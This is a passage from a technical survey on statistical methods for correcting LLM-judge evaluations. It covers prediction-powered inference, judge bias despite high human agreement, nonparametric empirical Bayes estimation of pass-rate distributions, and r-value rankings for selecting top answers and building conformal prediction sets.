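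Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 0.106, as if there were 57 human labels. In general, the equivalent number of labels is

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

where ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores and N is the total number of items. The example implies that ρ² is 0.52. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

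### PPI or sensitivity and specificity?

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the older Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the chance of passing a correct answer, and its specificity q₀, the chance of failing a wrong one. It solves the earlier equation for the judge's pass rate p to get the true share of correct answers:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With p = 0.66, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, this gives 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60, the true share in that example. But dividing by 0.6 also magnifies every sampling error by two-thirds. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variances of both kinds of correction. For this judge, with 1,000 unlabelled and 100 labelled answers, their formulas give these standard errors:

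| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 0.049 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.067 |
| PPI | 0.045 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.039 |

In this case, the sensitivity–specificity correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. It uses the labelled answers only to measure the judge's error rates, even though they are also a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as possible for binary verdicts.

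That comparison assumes that the labelled answers come from the same population as the others. Suppose they come from an older, better system that gets 90% right. The same judge passes 84% of that system's answers, so PPI adds 6 points to the new system's 66% and gives 72%, when the truth is 60%. The sensitivity–specificity formula still gives 60%, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for this reason. However, the error rates may differ if the new system makes subtler mistakes. When the user can label a random sample of the new system's answers, PPI is the better choice.

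Measuring the two error rates separately also lets the user collect more labels of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* starts with about ten correct and ten wrong answers and uses the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two kinds. Without that step, an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labels for a judge with the error rates above and a pass rate of 30%, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

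### Why high agreement doesn't make a judge safe

Researchers often check a judge against a few human ratings, report high agreement and then run ordinary statistical tests on the raw judge scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges that favour one of two equally good groups. For most agreement measures on five-point ratings, the false positive rate peaked at an agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers call almost perfect, and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. With continuous scores, the false positive rate kept rising as the judge's correlation with human ratings increased.

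Random noise in a judge's scores lowers agreement with human ratings, but it also makes bias toward one system harder to detect. Suppose that two systems are equally good, that human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and that the judge adds 0.3 points to every score of system B. With 200 answers per system and judge noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation with human ratings within each system is 0.55, and an ordinary significance test gives a false positive 38% of the time. Reducing the noise to 0.5 raises the correlation to 0.89 and the false-positive rate to 77%. The bonus doesn't affect the correlation because it raises all of B's scores by the same amount.

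On a rating scale, the risk eventually falls because scores are rounded. If the judge's bias is 0.3 points and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, an answer that deserves a 3 gets a 4 about a quarter of the time. With almost no noise, the biased score of 3.3 always rounds to 3, so the bias disappears. On a seven-point scale, where half a point is smaller relative to the spread of the ratings, the peak in risk moves to between 0.92 and 0.95.

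For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk of false positives. But with a strongly biased judge, about 37% of tests still gave false positives when Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81.

Arawjo also gives a real example of 860 student essays on four topics. The average score of six LLM judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters, and a standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. After a PPI correction with 30 labels per topic, p was 0.31. Across 300 random choices of the labelled essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

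### Corrected rank tests and their limits

Researchers often compare ratings with rank tests, which use only the order of the scores. PPI doesn't apply to most of these tests directly, because it corrects averages over items and an item's rank usually depends on all the other items. Arawjo therefore restates each of those tests in terms of a quantity that any subset of the data can estimate. For the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two independent groups, it is

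θ = P(A > B) + ½ P(A = B) − ½

θ is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. The corrected estimate is the human θ on the labelled items plus λ times the judge's θ difference (unlabelled minus labelled items). If the human θ is 0.02, the judge's θ is 0.12 on the unlabelled items and 0.10 on the labelled ones, and λ is 0.7, the corrected estimate is 0.034, so A beats B in 53.4% of pairs. The judge's scores alone would give about 62%.

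Similar reformulations work for Wilcoxon's test, which compares two systems on the same items, and for the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares three or more independent groups. The Friedman test, which compares three or more systems on the same items, needs no reformulation because it ranks the systems separately within each item. The table shows how often each test found a difference in simulations. The values in the false-positive columns should be 5%.

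| Test | False positives, raw judge scores | False positives, corrected | Worst case, random labels | Worst case, non-random labels | Real differences found, corrected | Real differences found, human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney | 15.4% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 25.5% | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| Wilcoxon | 15.6% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 18.0% | 32.8% | 14.5% |
| Friedman | 17.2% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 59.0% | 51.2% | 36.0% |
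| Kruskal–Wallis | 15.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 89.0% | 41.8% |

The worst cases with random labels are probably mostly due to chance, because each is the highest of about 2,000 results, each from only 200 simulated tests. On real judge data, the corrected rank tests had false-positive rates of 4.3% to 5.6%.

Non-random labelling is a more serious problem. If someone labels only the answers that look suspicious, the judge's average error on them may differ from its average error on the rest, and PPI would then apply the wrong correction to all the answers. As with conformal prediction, the developer also can't have used the labelled answers to improve the judge. For paired tests, people have to label the same items for every system.

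Few labels cause trouble too, because the best weight λ is itself an estimate. With 15 to 50 labels, ordinary PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone. Arawjo's version resamples the labelled items and computes the share τ of resamples in which the estimated weight is at least 0.5. It then uses

λ = w × (estimated weight) + (1 − w) × τ, with w = m / (m + 20)

With 30 labels, an estimated weight of 0.65 and τ = 0.9, the result is 0.75. The method also widens the interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty in λ. The package still does not report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or group.

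In a final check of the whole package on 717,600 simulated data sets, some with a biased judge, the intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for every kind of score. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the data came from the same distributions that had guided the choice of methods.

The package also has no safeguard yet for perfect agreement. If judge and human agree on all 30 labelled items, the estimated bias and its standard error are both zero, just as the Wald interval has zero width after 20 passes out of 20. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items for each system, one that the judge scores a step too high and one that it scores a step too low, and disclosing them in the results.

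## Can the distribution of true quality be learned from the scores?

Two systems with the same average pass rate can differ in how quality varies between their answers. If the average is 80%, the judge might pass every answer in 80% of runs, or always pass four-fifths of the answers and always fail the rest. This difference matters when estimating the quality of a single answer, because the spread of latent scores determines how far to shrink a noisy score. The Normal-Normal and beta-binomial models assume a shape for the distribution of latent scores, G. Nonparametric empirical Bayes lets G take any shape, but still models how observed scores arise from a latent score θ.

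### Finding the best-fitting distribution

The standard estimate of G is the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator (NPMLE), the distribution that makes the observed scores x₁, …, xₙ most probable:

maximize Σ log ∫ p(xᵢ | θ) dG(θ)

The integral averages the probability of score xᵢ over all the latent scores in G. Robbins proposed the method in 1950, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz developed it in 1956 (Koenker and Gu, *REBayes*). Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, under certain conditions, the estimate converges to the true G as the number of items grows. One condition, which often fails for pass/fail verdicts, is that the data can distinguish the true G from every other distribution.

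A program can find the NPMLE with the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm:

1. Lay a fine grid of possible latent scores θ₁, …, θ_K and give each the same weight w_k.
2. For each answer, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each grid point given the answer's score: r_ik = w_k p(xᵢ | θ_k) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(xᵢ | θⱼ).
3. Replace each w_k with the average of r_ik over all answers, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

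Suppose the grid has only three pass rates, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a starting weight of one third. An answer that passes three times out of three then has probabilities of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.79 of having each rate, and the order is reversed for an answer that fails all three times. If half of the answers pass every time and the other half fail every time, the first round changes the weights to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.40, and further rounds remove more weight from the middle.

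Nan Laird showed in 1978 that step 3 leaves the NPMLE unchanged. EM can take many rounds to reach it. But the objective is concave in the weights, so every local maximum is a global one, and Koenker and Mizera used this to develop a much faster method in *Convex Optimization, Shape Constraints, Compound Decisions, and Empirical Bayes Rules* (2014). The method is available in the R package REBayes, which handles normal and binomial data, among others, and needs a licence for the optimization program MOSEK (Koenker, *Package {REBayes}*, 2026).

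The solution usually consists of a few separate points, even if true quality varies smoothly. Bruce Lindsay explained why in the 1980s. Shifting a little weight to a latent score θ changes the log-likelihood at the rate

D(θ) = Σ p(xᵢ | θ) / f(xᵢ) − n

where f(xᵢ) is the probability of xᵢ under the current G. At the best G, D(θ) is never positive, and it is exactly zero wherever G has weight. D is a smooth curve, so it normally touches zero at only a few points. Oh, Lachos and Seo (2026), in *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood*, give Lindsay's general result that there is always a solution with at most as many points as observations. The points therefore don't show that answers fall into a few quality classes.

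### A free prior still needs a noise model

The NPMLE makes no assumption about the shape of G, but it does assume a noise distribution p(x | θ). People who call a method "nonparametric" often blur this distinction. Tweedie's formula makes it visible. If the noise is normal with variance σ², then for any G

E[θ | x] = x + σ² · d/dx log f(x)

where f is the density of the observed scores. Differentiating f(x) under the integral brings down a factor (θ − x)/σ², and dividing by f(x) turns this into (E[θ | x] − x)/σ². The prior drops out of the formula because everything the posterior mean needs from it is already in f. The normal noise doesn't drop out, since it supplies the factor.

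The formula pulls a score toward values where scores are common, which may not be near the overall average. In the table, half of the latent scores are −2 and half are 2, and the noise variance is 1. The Normal-Normal model uses the correct mean (0) and variance (4) of the latent scores.

| Observed score | Tweedie's formula | Normal-Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.4 |

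The Normal-Normal model lowers a score of 1, although the latent score behind it is almost certainly 2. The answers are still in the same order in both columns, because no prior can reverse the order when the noise is normal and equally large for every answer.

The noise distribution can't also be left free if each answer has only one score, because two opposite explanations fit any data perfectly. Either all answers are equally good and the scores differ only through noise, or there is no noise and the scores are the true qualities. Repeated scores help, since differences between scores of the same answer contain only noise. Assuming some structure for the noise also helps. Oh and colleagues model the noise as a mixture of zero-centred normals with different variances and estimate the distribution of variances with an NPMLE. This allows heavy tails but requires the noise to be symmetric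 with a single peak. They apply the method to regression, not judge scores.

Tweedie's formula doesn't work for verdicts or ratings, which have no density to differentiate. For m pass/fail verdicts on an answer, a binomial distribution replaces the normal one, as in the beta-binomial model, and θ is the answer's pass rate. If each verdict uses its own randomly drawn prompt wording, the verdicts stay independent and θ is the average pass rate over wordings. If all the verdicts on an answer share one random wording, they are no longer independent, and the estimated G mixes differences in quality with differences in wording.

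For ratings from 1 to 5, the counterpart is a multinomial distribution with five probabilities per answer. G then describes combinations of these five probabilities, and even a coarse grid in steps of 0.05 has 10,626 points. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) avoids this grid by giving the probabilities a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to several categories, but this again fixes the prior's shape. Another option is to keep the ordered-logit link between ratings and a single latent score and leave only the distribution of that score free.

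### Three verdicts can't tell these distributions apart

The probability of s passes in m verdicts is C(m, s) θˢ(1 − θ)^(m−s), a polynomial of degree m in θ. Its average over all answers depends only on the averages of θ, θ², …, θᵐ, which are the first m moments of G. Scoring more answers makes the estimates of these m moments more precise but does not determine the higher moments.

Here are two distributions of pass rates:

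- Distribution A has pass rates of 0.3 and 0.7, each for half of the answers.
- Distribution B has pass rates of 0 for 8% of the answers, 0.5 for 84% and 1 for 8%.

A and B have the same averages of θ, θ² and θ³, which are 0.5, 0.29 and 0.185. The average of θ⁴ is 0.1241 for A and 0.1325 for B.

| Passes | Share of answers under A | Share of answers under B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
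| 2 of 3 | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| 0 of 3 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 4 of 4 | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 26.5% | 31.5% |

With three verdicts per answer, even a million answers couldn't distinguish A from B. A thousand answers would usually be enough with four verdicts per answer, because about 265 would pass exactly twice under A and about 315 under B, with a standard error of about 14.

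If the observed shares match the first four rows, A and B are both NPMLEs, and so are infinitely many other distributions. D(θ) is then zero everywhere, so the likelihood gives no reason to prefer one pass rate over another. The software returns whichever solution its grid and starting point lead to. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the fitted shares are always unique, even when G is not. Often the observed shares don't match any G exactly, because of sampling error. The NPMLE is then unique but has very few points, at most three with five verdicts per answer.

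Frederic Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s with short psychological tests. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a lower bound on the error. It measures error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which pass rates must change to turn one distribution into another. The distance between A and B is 0.22, so any estimate from three verdicts is off by at least 0.11 for one of them. In general, for every method there is some G for which the expected error exceeds 1/(4m), however many items there are. Vinayak and colleagues proved that the NPMLE's error is also of order 1/m when m is small relative to the logarithm of the number of items. The raw pass shares have a larger error, of order 1/√m.

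Despite this limit, a few observations per item are sometimes enough to determine the whole distribution. Tian and colleagues give the example of a population of coins, each flipped twice, in which a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and the rest land once on each side. If θ is a coin's probability of heads, the average of θ is then 0.5 and that of θ² is 0.25, so the variance of θ is zero and every coin must be fair.

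Two verdicts always identify the mean and variance of the pass rates. The Normal-Normal model seems to work with so little data because these two moments fully specify its prior, with the normal assumption determining the rest.

### What this does to ranges and choices

The choice between A and B matters a great deal for an answer that passed all three times. Under A, its pass rate is 0.7 with 93% probability and never higher, so the posterior mean is 0.67. Under B, there is a 43% chance that the judge always passes it, and the posterior mean is 0.72. Even the posterior mean is uncertain here, unlike with Tweedie's formula, because for binomial data it equals

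E[θ | s passes in m] = (s + 1)/(m + 1) × P(s + 1 passes in m + 1) / P(s passes in m)

and the numerator requires one more verdict than the user has.

The ranges are affected more. If A is true and the software happens to return B, the fitted model assigns all its probability to a pass rate of exactly 0.5 for every answer with one or two passes. Its 95% range for those answers is therefore the single value 0.5, which is never the true pass rate. Across all answers, coverage is 34%. When B is true and A is fitted, it is 84%. Both fits reproduce the three-verdict data perfectly, so no check against those data would expose the problem.

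The order of the answers is safer when all have the same number of verdicts, because more passes never lower the posterior mean. With unequal numbers, the order can depend on G. For example, under A, an answer that passed five times out of six is slightly better than one that passed three out of three, with a posterior mean of 0.69 against 0.67. Under B, an answer with both passes and failures must have a pass rate of 0.5, so the one that passed three out of three is clearly better. Questions about the very best answers are even harder, because the three-verdict shares above are consistent with anywhere from 0% to almost 14% of answers having a pass rate of at least 0.9.

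Smoothing G can prevent ranges that shrink to a single point. *Fast nonparametric near-maximum likelihood estimation of a mixing density* (Chae, Martin and Walker, 2017) uses an algorithm that approaches the NPMLE gradually, with a smooth estimate at every step, and stops it early. *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (Kim and Sen, 2026) models G as a mixture of normal distributions and estimates their common width from the data. It proves that the average coverage of its 95% sets across all items approaches 95% as the number of items grows. In a simulation with two clusters of latent scores, the sets averaged 3.31 in length, against 3.92 for the usual score ± 1.96 standard errors.

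Those results assume normal noise, so they suit log-odds better than verdicts. With three verdicts, a smoothed G would look more believable than A or B, but its smoothness would come from the method, not the data.

### What is known from tests of language models

No published study appears to have applied the NPMLE to LLM judge scores, so its performance on them is unknown. Existing models of repeated verdicts are parametric. They include the two beta-binomials of Qu and colleagues and the model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025). The nearest evidence comes from studies in which a model attempts each problem many times and a program checks the answers, which gives the same kind of count as repeated verdicts.

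Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, measured the ambiguity on public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. They estimated the probability that a model fails 1,000 times in a row, averaged over the problems. For Llama-3-8B on 128 mathematics problems, the full data give 6.7%. Even without sampling error, the counts from 16 attempts per problem would be compatible with anything from 0.09% to 16.8%. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to 6.6%–6.8%.

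A parametric prior gives a single estimate, but that estimate can be inaccurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, a beta-binomial model fitted to the 64-attempt counts predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, while the estimate from the full data was 0.21%. Nearly all of the 0.21% came from one hard problem out of 127, a pattern that a single beta distribution can't represent. Singh and Singh chose their four test cases deliberately, so the results don't show how common such errors are.

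A user can report the range of results from every G that fits the data, instead of picking one G. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives a method for this. The method computes the share of problems with at least k successes for many values of k. It keeps each G whose predicted shares are close enough to the observed ones, with a tolerance based on the sampling variance that this G implies. It then uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest among the remaining distributions. The resulting interval has at least 95% coverage for any number of problems and attempts, provided the attempts are independent.

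The width of the interval depends on the quantity being estimated. A small DeepSeek model made 128 attempts at each of 1,060 problems. The interval for the share of problems it solves at least half the time was 57% to 65%. The interval for the share it can ever solve was wider, at 89% to 100%, because a problem with no successes may still have a tiny chance of one.

Ye also tested the common shortcut of treating each problem's observed success rate as its true one and bootstrapping over problems. The goal was to estimate a smoothed version of the share of problems that the model can ever solve. With 32 attempts per problem, resampled from real data, the shortcut's 95% intervals never contained the true value in the worst of the eight combinations of model and test. Resampling problems can't correct the error, because each resample contains the same noisy success rates.

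## How can we estimate which answers belong among the best without assuming a distribution?

Suppose a developer wants to keep the best 10% of a thousand answers. Taking the 100 highest judge scores works badly if some scores are much noisier than others, because noise lifts mediocre answers to the top. A better basis is the posterior probability that an answer's latent score is in the top fraction β:

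V_β = P(θᵢ ≥ θ_β, given the data on answer i)

Here θ_β is the latent score that a fraction β of all answers reach or exceed. In the earlier Normal-Normal example, V₀.₁ was 0.76 for answer A and 0.19 for answer B.

### From top-fraction probabilities to r-values

The order of the answers can change with β, because an answer that is very likely to be in the top 20% may have almost no chance of being in the top 1%. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, combine the probabilities for all values of β into one number, the r-value:

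r = the smallest β for which V_β ≥ λ_β

The cut-off λ_β is set so that exactly a fraction β of the answers have V_β at or above it. An answer with an r-value of 0.05 therefore just makes the top 5% when the answers are ranked by their probability of belonging there, and smaller r-values are better.

In the Normal-Normal model, V_β reaches λ_β when the observed score reaches a threshold that depends on its noise variance:

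t_β(σ²) = θ_β(1 + σ²/τ²) − μσ²/τ² − z_β σ√(σ² + τ²)/τ

The constant z_β is chosen so that a fraction β of the answers pass, and λ_β is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z_β.

Suppose half the answers have A's noise variance of 0.25 and half have B's variance of 4, with μ = 0 and τ² = 1 as before. For the top 10%, θ_β is 1.28, z_β is 0.67 and λ_β is 0.25. The threshold is 1.23 for the precise scores and 3.41 for the noisy ones, so A passes with a score of 2.0 and B fails with 2.5. Repeating the calculation for other fractions gives r-values of about 0.02 for A and 0.17 for B.

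In that case, the posterior mean would have given the same order. Here are two other answers from the same population for which it doesn't:

| | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 4 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Probability of being in the top 10% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Selected for the top 10% by r-value? | no | yes |

D has the lower posterior mean but the wider posterior, so it has a better chance of being exceptional. Ranking by r-value penalizes noise more than ranking by raw score does, but less than ranking by posterior mean does.

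A slightly noisy score can have a lower threshold for the top 10% than a score without noise. In this example, the threshold is 1.28 without noise, falls to 1.19 at a noise variance of 0.09, returns to 1.28 at 0.38 and then keeps rising. An answer measured without error at 1.25 is certainly outside the top 10%, but an answer with the same score and some noise might belong there.

Henderson and Newton prove that, under certain conditions, their ranking maximizes the expected overlap between the reported top fraction and the true one. The same ranking does this for every fraction β, so the user doesn't have to choose β in advance.

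Henderson and Newton also used a beta-binomial model to test r-values on basketball players' free throws, which have the same structure as a judge's pass/fail verdicts when the number of verdicts varies. By the end of December 2013, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his free throws that season. He ranked 12th by posterior mean and 2nd by r-value, and he finished the season with the highest success rate among players who qualified for the official ranking. This is only one player, but r-values also identified the best shooters more accurately on average when Henderson and Newton simulated the players' true abilities from the full-season data.

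The optimality of r-values depends on having the right model. In simulations, they lost some accuracy when the latent scores had heavier tails than the assumed normal distribution.

### Counting how often an answer ranks near the top

For probabilities and judge ratings, Zeng and colleagues propose replacing the normal calculation with a count. They rank all K answers separately within each perturbation sample and estimate

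V at β = k/K ≈ share of samples in which the answer ranks among the top k

This estimate uses only the order of the scores within each sample. A score misparsed as 100 on a ten-point scale therefore counts only as one first place, and a strict wording that lowers every answer's score by the same amount has no effect.

Suppose a judge scores four answers under ten wordings of the prompt, with these results:

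| Answer | Share of samples in the top 1 | Share of samples in the top 2 | r-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | above 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | above 1/2 |

At k = 1, one of the four answers should pass, so λ is the highest top-1 share, 0.5, and only answer 1 passes. At k = 2, λ is the second-highest top-2 share, also 0.5, so answer 2 passes as well. Separating answers 3 and 4 requires the top-3 shares.

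Answer 1 ranks first even though it finishes third or fourth in half of the samples, while answer 2 finishes in the top two in 90% of them. This ranking suits someone who wants the answer most likely to be the best, but someone who mainly wants to avoid a poor answer would prefer answer 2.

The order also depends on how the program sets λ. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6, answer 1 would fail at both levels and answer 2 would come first. Zeng and colleagues give a formula for λ in the Normal-Normal model but state no rule for the top-k shares. The example uses the rule from the *Supplementary Material* of Henderson and Newton (2015), who compute V_β for every unit on a grid of fractions and take the matching quantile at each grid point. If an r-value has several solutions, they use the smallest. Units with identical data get the same r-value and share an average rank, so two units tied for fourth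 and fifth place both rank 4.5.

Judge ratings also create ties within a sample, and Zeng and colleagues give no rule for these either. Suppose three answers get a 5 under every wording. If the software breaks ties by list order, their top-1 shares are 1, 0 and 0, which looks like strong evidence for the answer listed first. Splitting first place equally gives each answer 1/3, and the top-k shares still add up to k.

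Shares based on a few samples are imprecise. With ten independent samples, a share of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16, so the difference between answers 1 and 2 in the top-1 column could easily be due to chance.

### Do both methods estimate the same probability?

Zeng and colleagues describe the top-k share as an estimate of the same V_β that the Normal-Normal formula calculates. This is true if each sample is a draw from the joint posterior of the latent scores and there are enough answers for the top k of K to represent the top fraction of the population. In their software manual, *R-Values for Ranking in High-Dimensional Settings*, Henderson and Newton (2021) likewise specify posterior samples of each latent quantity as the input for computing r-values from samples.

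Each score from a reworded prompt is a latent score plus noise, not a posterior draw. An answer's top-k share therefore measures how often its noisy score ranks in the top k, which is not the probability that its latent score belongs there.

Suppose two answers have latent scores of 1 and 0, and each wording adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The better answer then wins on 76% of wordings. If the averages after ten wordings are 1 and 0, their difference has a standard error of 0.45, and the probability that the first answer is better is about 99% with a flat prior. After 100 wordings, there is practically no doubt that the first answer is better, but it still wins on only about 76% of wordings. Using more wordings makes the estimate of this share more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between wordings.

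The two methods can also disagree about the order. In a toy example, Zeng and colleagues compare a stable candidate, whose score follows N(1, 1), with an unstable one, whose score follows N(0, 1000). The unstable candidate scores higher 48.74% of the time. (The paper gives 48.47%, apparently with two digits swapped.)

With two more unstable candidates of the same kind, the stable candidate ranks first in only 13% of samples, and each unstable one ranks first in 29%. Counting first places thus puts the stable candidate last, although it has the highest average score. The Normal-Normal model puts it first. If the observed scores are 1 for the stable candidate and 0 for the others, and the prior is N(0, 1), the stable candidate has a 37% chance of having the highest latent score, against 21% for each of the others. The model shrinks the unstable scores toward the average, whereas counting first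 places uses their extreme values without adjustment.

The only direct comparison of the two methods uses Zeng and colleagues' image classifiers, which have small retrained modules and produce samples closer to posterior draws. The table shows how many wrong classes, on average, rank ahead of the correct one within the selected set.

| Network | Ordinary score | r-value from top-k shares | r-value from the normal formula |
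|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.159 | 1.092 | 1.082 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.497 | 0.351 | 0.348 |
| ViT-Base | 0.294 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| ViT-Large | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.164 |

The two kinds of r-value gave similar results for three of the networks. The scores were logits, for which a normal model is plausible, so this agreement is weak evidence that the two kinds would also agree on bounded ratings.

With reworded prompts, the bootstrap brings the count closer to its target. The program draws wordings with replacement, averages each answer's scores over the drawn wordings and ranks the averages. Repeating this many times shows how often each answer's average is in the top k. The uncertainty now decreases as the number of wordings grows. Using the same drawn wordings for every answer still cancels out differences in overall strictness between wordings. But the bootstrap does not pull extreme averages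 toward the overall mean, and it treats an answer's average as free of error if its ratings are identical under every wording.

Another option is to assume a model for the noise but estimate the prior without assuming its shape. Henderson and Newton's software can do this with the NPMLE for normal scores, pass/fail counts and other types of data. The NPMLE is a discrete distribution, so the top fraction can be ambiguous. If half of the answers have a latent pass rate of 0.7 and none has a higher one, no latent pass rate separates the top 10% from the rest. The software smooths the estimated distribution by default, which avoids this problem but adds detail that the data may not support.

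### Smaller sets of candidate labels

Zeng and colleagues use the r-value as the error score for conformal prediction in most of their experiments. The choice of error score doesn't affect the coverage guarantee, but a score that more reliably ranks correct labels ahead of wrong ones should produce smaller prediction sets.

The main tests used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description. GPT-4.1 reworded the description of each class, and CLIP scored every image against all the versions. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zeng and colleagues used 1,500 images to set the cut-off and 1,500 for testing, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The table gives the average number of labels per set at a target coverage of 95%.

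| Data set | r-value | Average over wordings | One score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | 5.7 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.5 | 23.5 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| EuroSAT | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Coverage was between 94.7% and 95.8% throughout. On ImageNet, the r-value sets were 17% smaller than the sets based on averages and 44% smaller than those based on one score. However, for what appears to be the same model and data set, the appendix lists average sizes of 8.6 for r-values, 8.9 for averages and 10.2 for one score, which are reductions of only about 3% and 16%. The paper does not explain the difference.

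The paper's analysis treats averaging as the r-value method with zero noise variance, and the r-value method approaches averaging as the number of samples grows. With 30 wordings, ranking by a posterior for the long-run average score should therefore give nearly the same order as ranking by the averages themselves. If r-values still do substantially better, this suggests that instability across wordings is itself a sign of a wrong label. The variance would then be useful for that reason, rather than as a measure of uncertainty about the average.

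The gains were smaller for more accurate models. Among eight newer models tested on ImageNet, the least accurate and the most accurate gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | r-value | Average over wordings | One score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-B/32 | 65.6% | 13.0 | 14.4 | 19.6 |
| MobileCLIP2-S4 | 79.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The two models come from different families, so accuracy may not be the only cause. But the advantage over averaging also fell within the MobileCLIP2 family, from 8.2% for S2 to 1.7% for S3 and 0.4% for S4. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong labels, so any method has fewer to remove.

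Zeng and colleagues tested a Llama language model with one billion parameters on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. The mean set size was 3.58 options with r-values and 3.61 with averages. R-values shrank the sets most in relative terms in marketing, from 2.87 to 2.75 options, but made them slightly larger in three subjects. In four subjects, the r-value sets contained at least 3.8 options and were practically useless, because dropping one random option from every fifth question would also average 3.8 options with 95% coverage.

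In another comparison, with four language models, the r-value sets were 3.5% to 7.5% smaller than those from the other two methods. The paper reports no coverage for these models or for MMLU, so we can't tell whether the smaller sets kept the same coverage.

R-values based on top-k shares produce many ties, so coverage needs checking. With four options, they can only be 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Suppose the correct option has these r-values in 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of questions, respectively. The cut-off for 95% coverage is then 3/4. Including options at the cut-off gives 98% coverage, but the published algorithm includes only options strictly below it, which gives 90%. To guarantee 95% coverage, the algorithm must include options tied at the cut-off or break the ties at random.

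The extra computation is modest when the user already collects repeated scores. Otherwise, most of the cost comes from producing the samples:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Training 1,000 small modules for ViT-Base | 28 minutes |
| Training 1,000 small modules for ViT-Large | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| Creating and evaluating 20 wordings of one question | 2–3 seconds |
| r-values and sets for 10,000 images, normal formula | about 2 seconds |
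| r-values and sets for 10,000 images, top-k shares | about 1 minute |

The modules also lowered the accuracy of the two ViT networks by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

### When does the theory guarantee smaller sets?

Zeng and colleagues support these results with a theorem about the expected size of the sets. The theorem assumes the Normal-Normal model and a cut-off above the average latent score, and its claims about the two alternatives are separate.

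For the comparison with a single score, the theorem assumes that the r-value method includes wrong candidates with moderately small noise no more often than the single-score method. The proof covers only very noisy candidates. As the noise variance of a wrong candidate grows, the chance of including it approaches 1/2 with a single score and 0 with the r-value. The theorem therefore assumes much of what a user would want it to prove. A weaker version requires only that the r-value method include wrong candidates less often on average over the distribution of noise variances.

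The theorem's comparison with averaging assumes that every candidate's noise variance exceeds some constant. An extension allows some candidates to fall below that constant if there are enough high-noise candidates to outweigh them. The appendix sets the constant at the variance where the threshold returns to its noise-free level, which was 0.38 in the earlier example.

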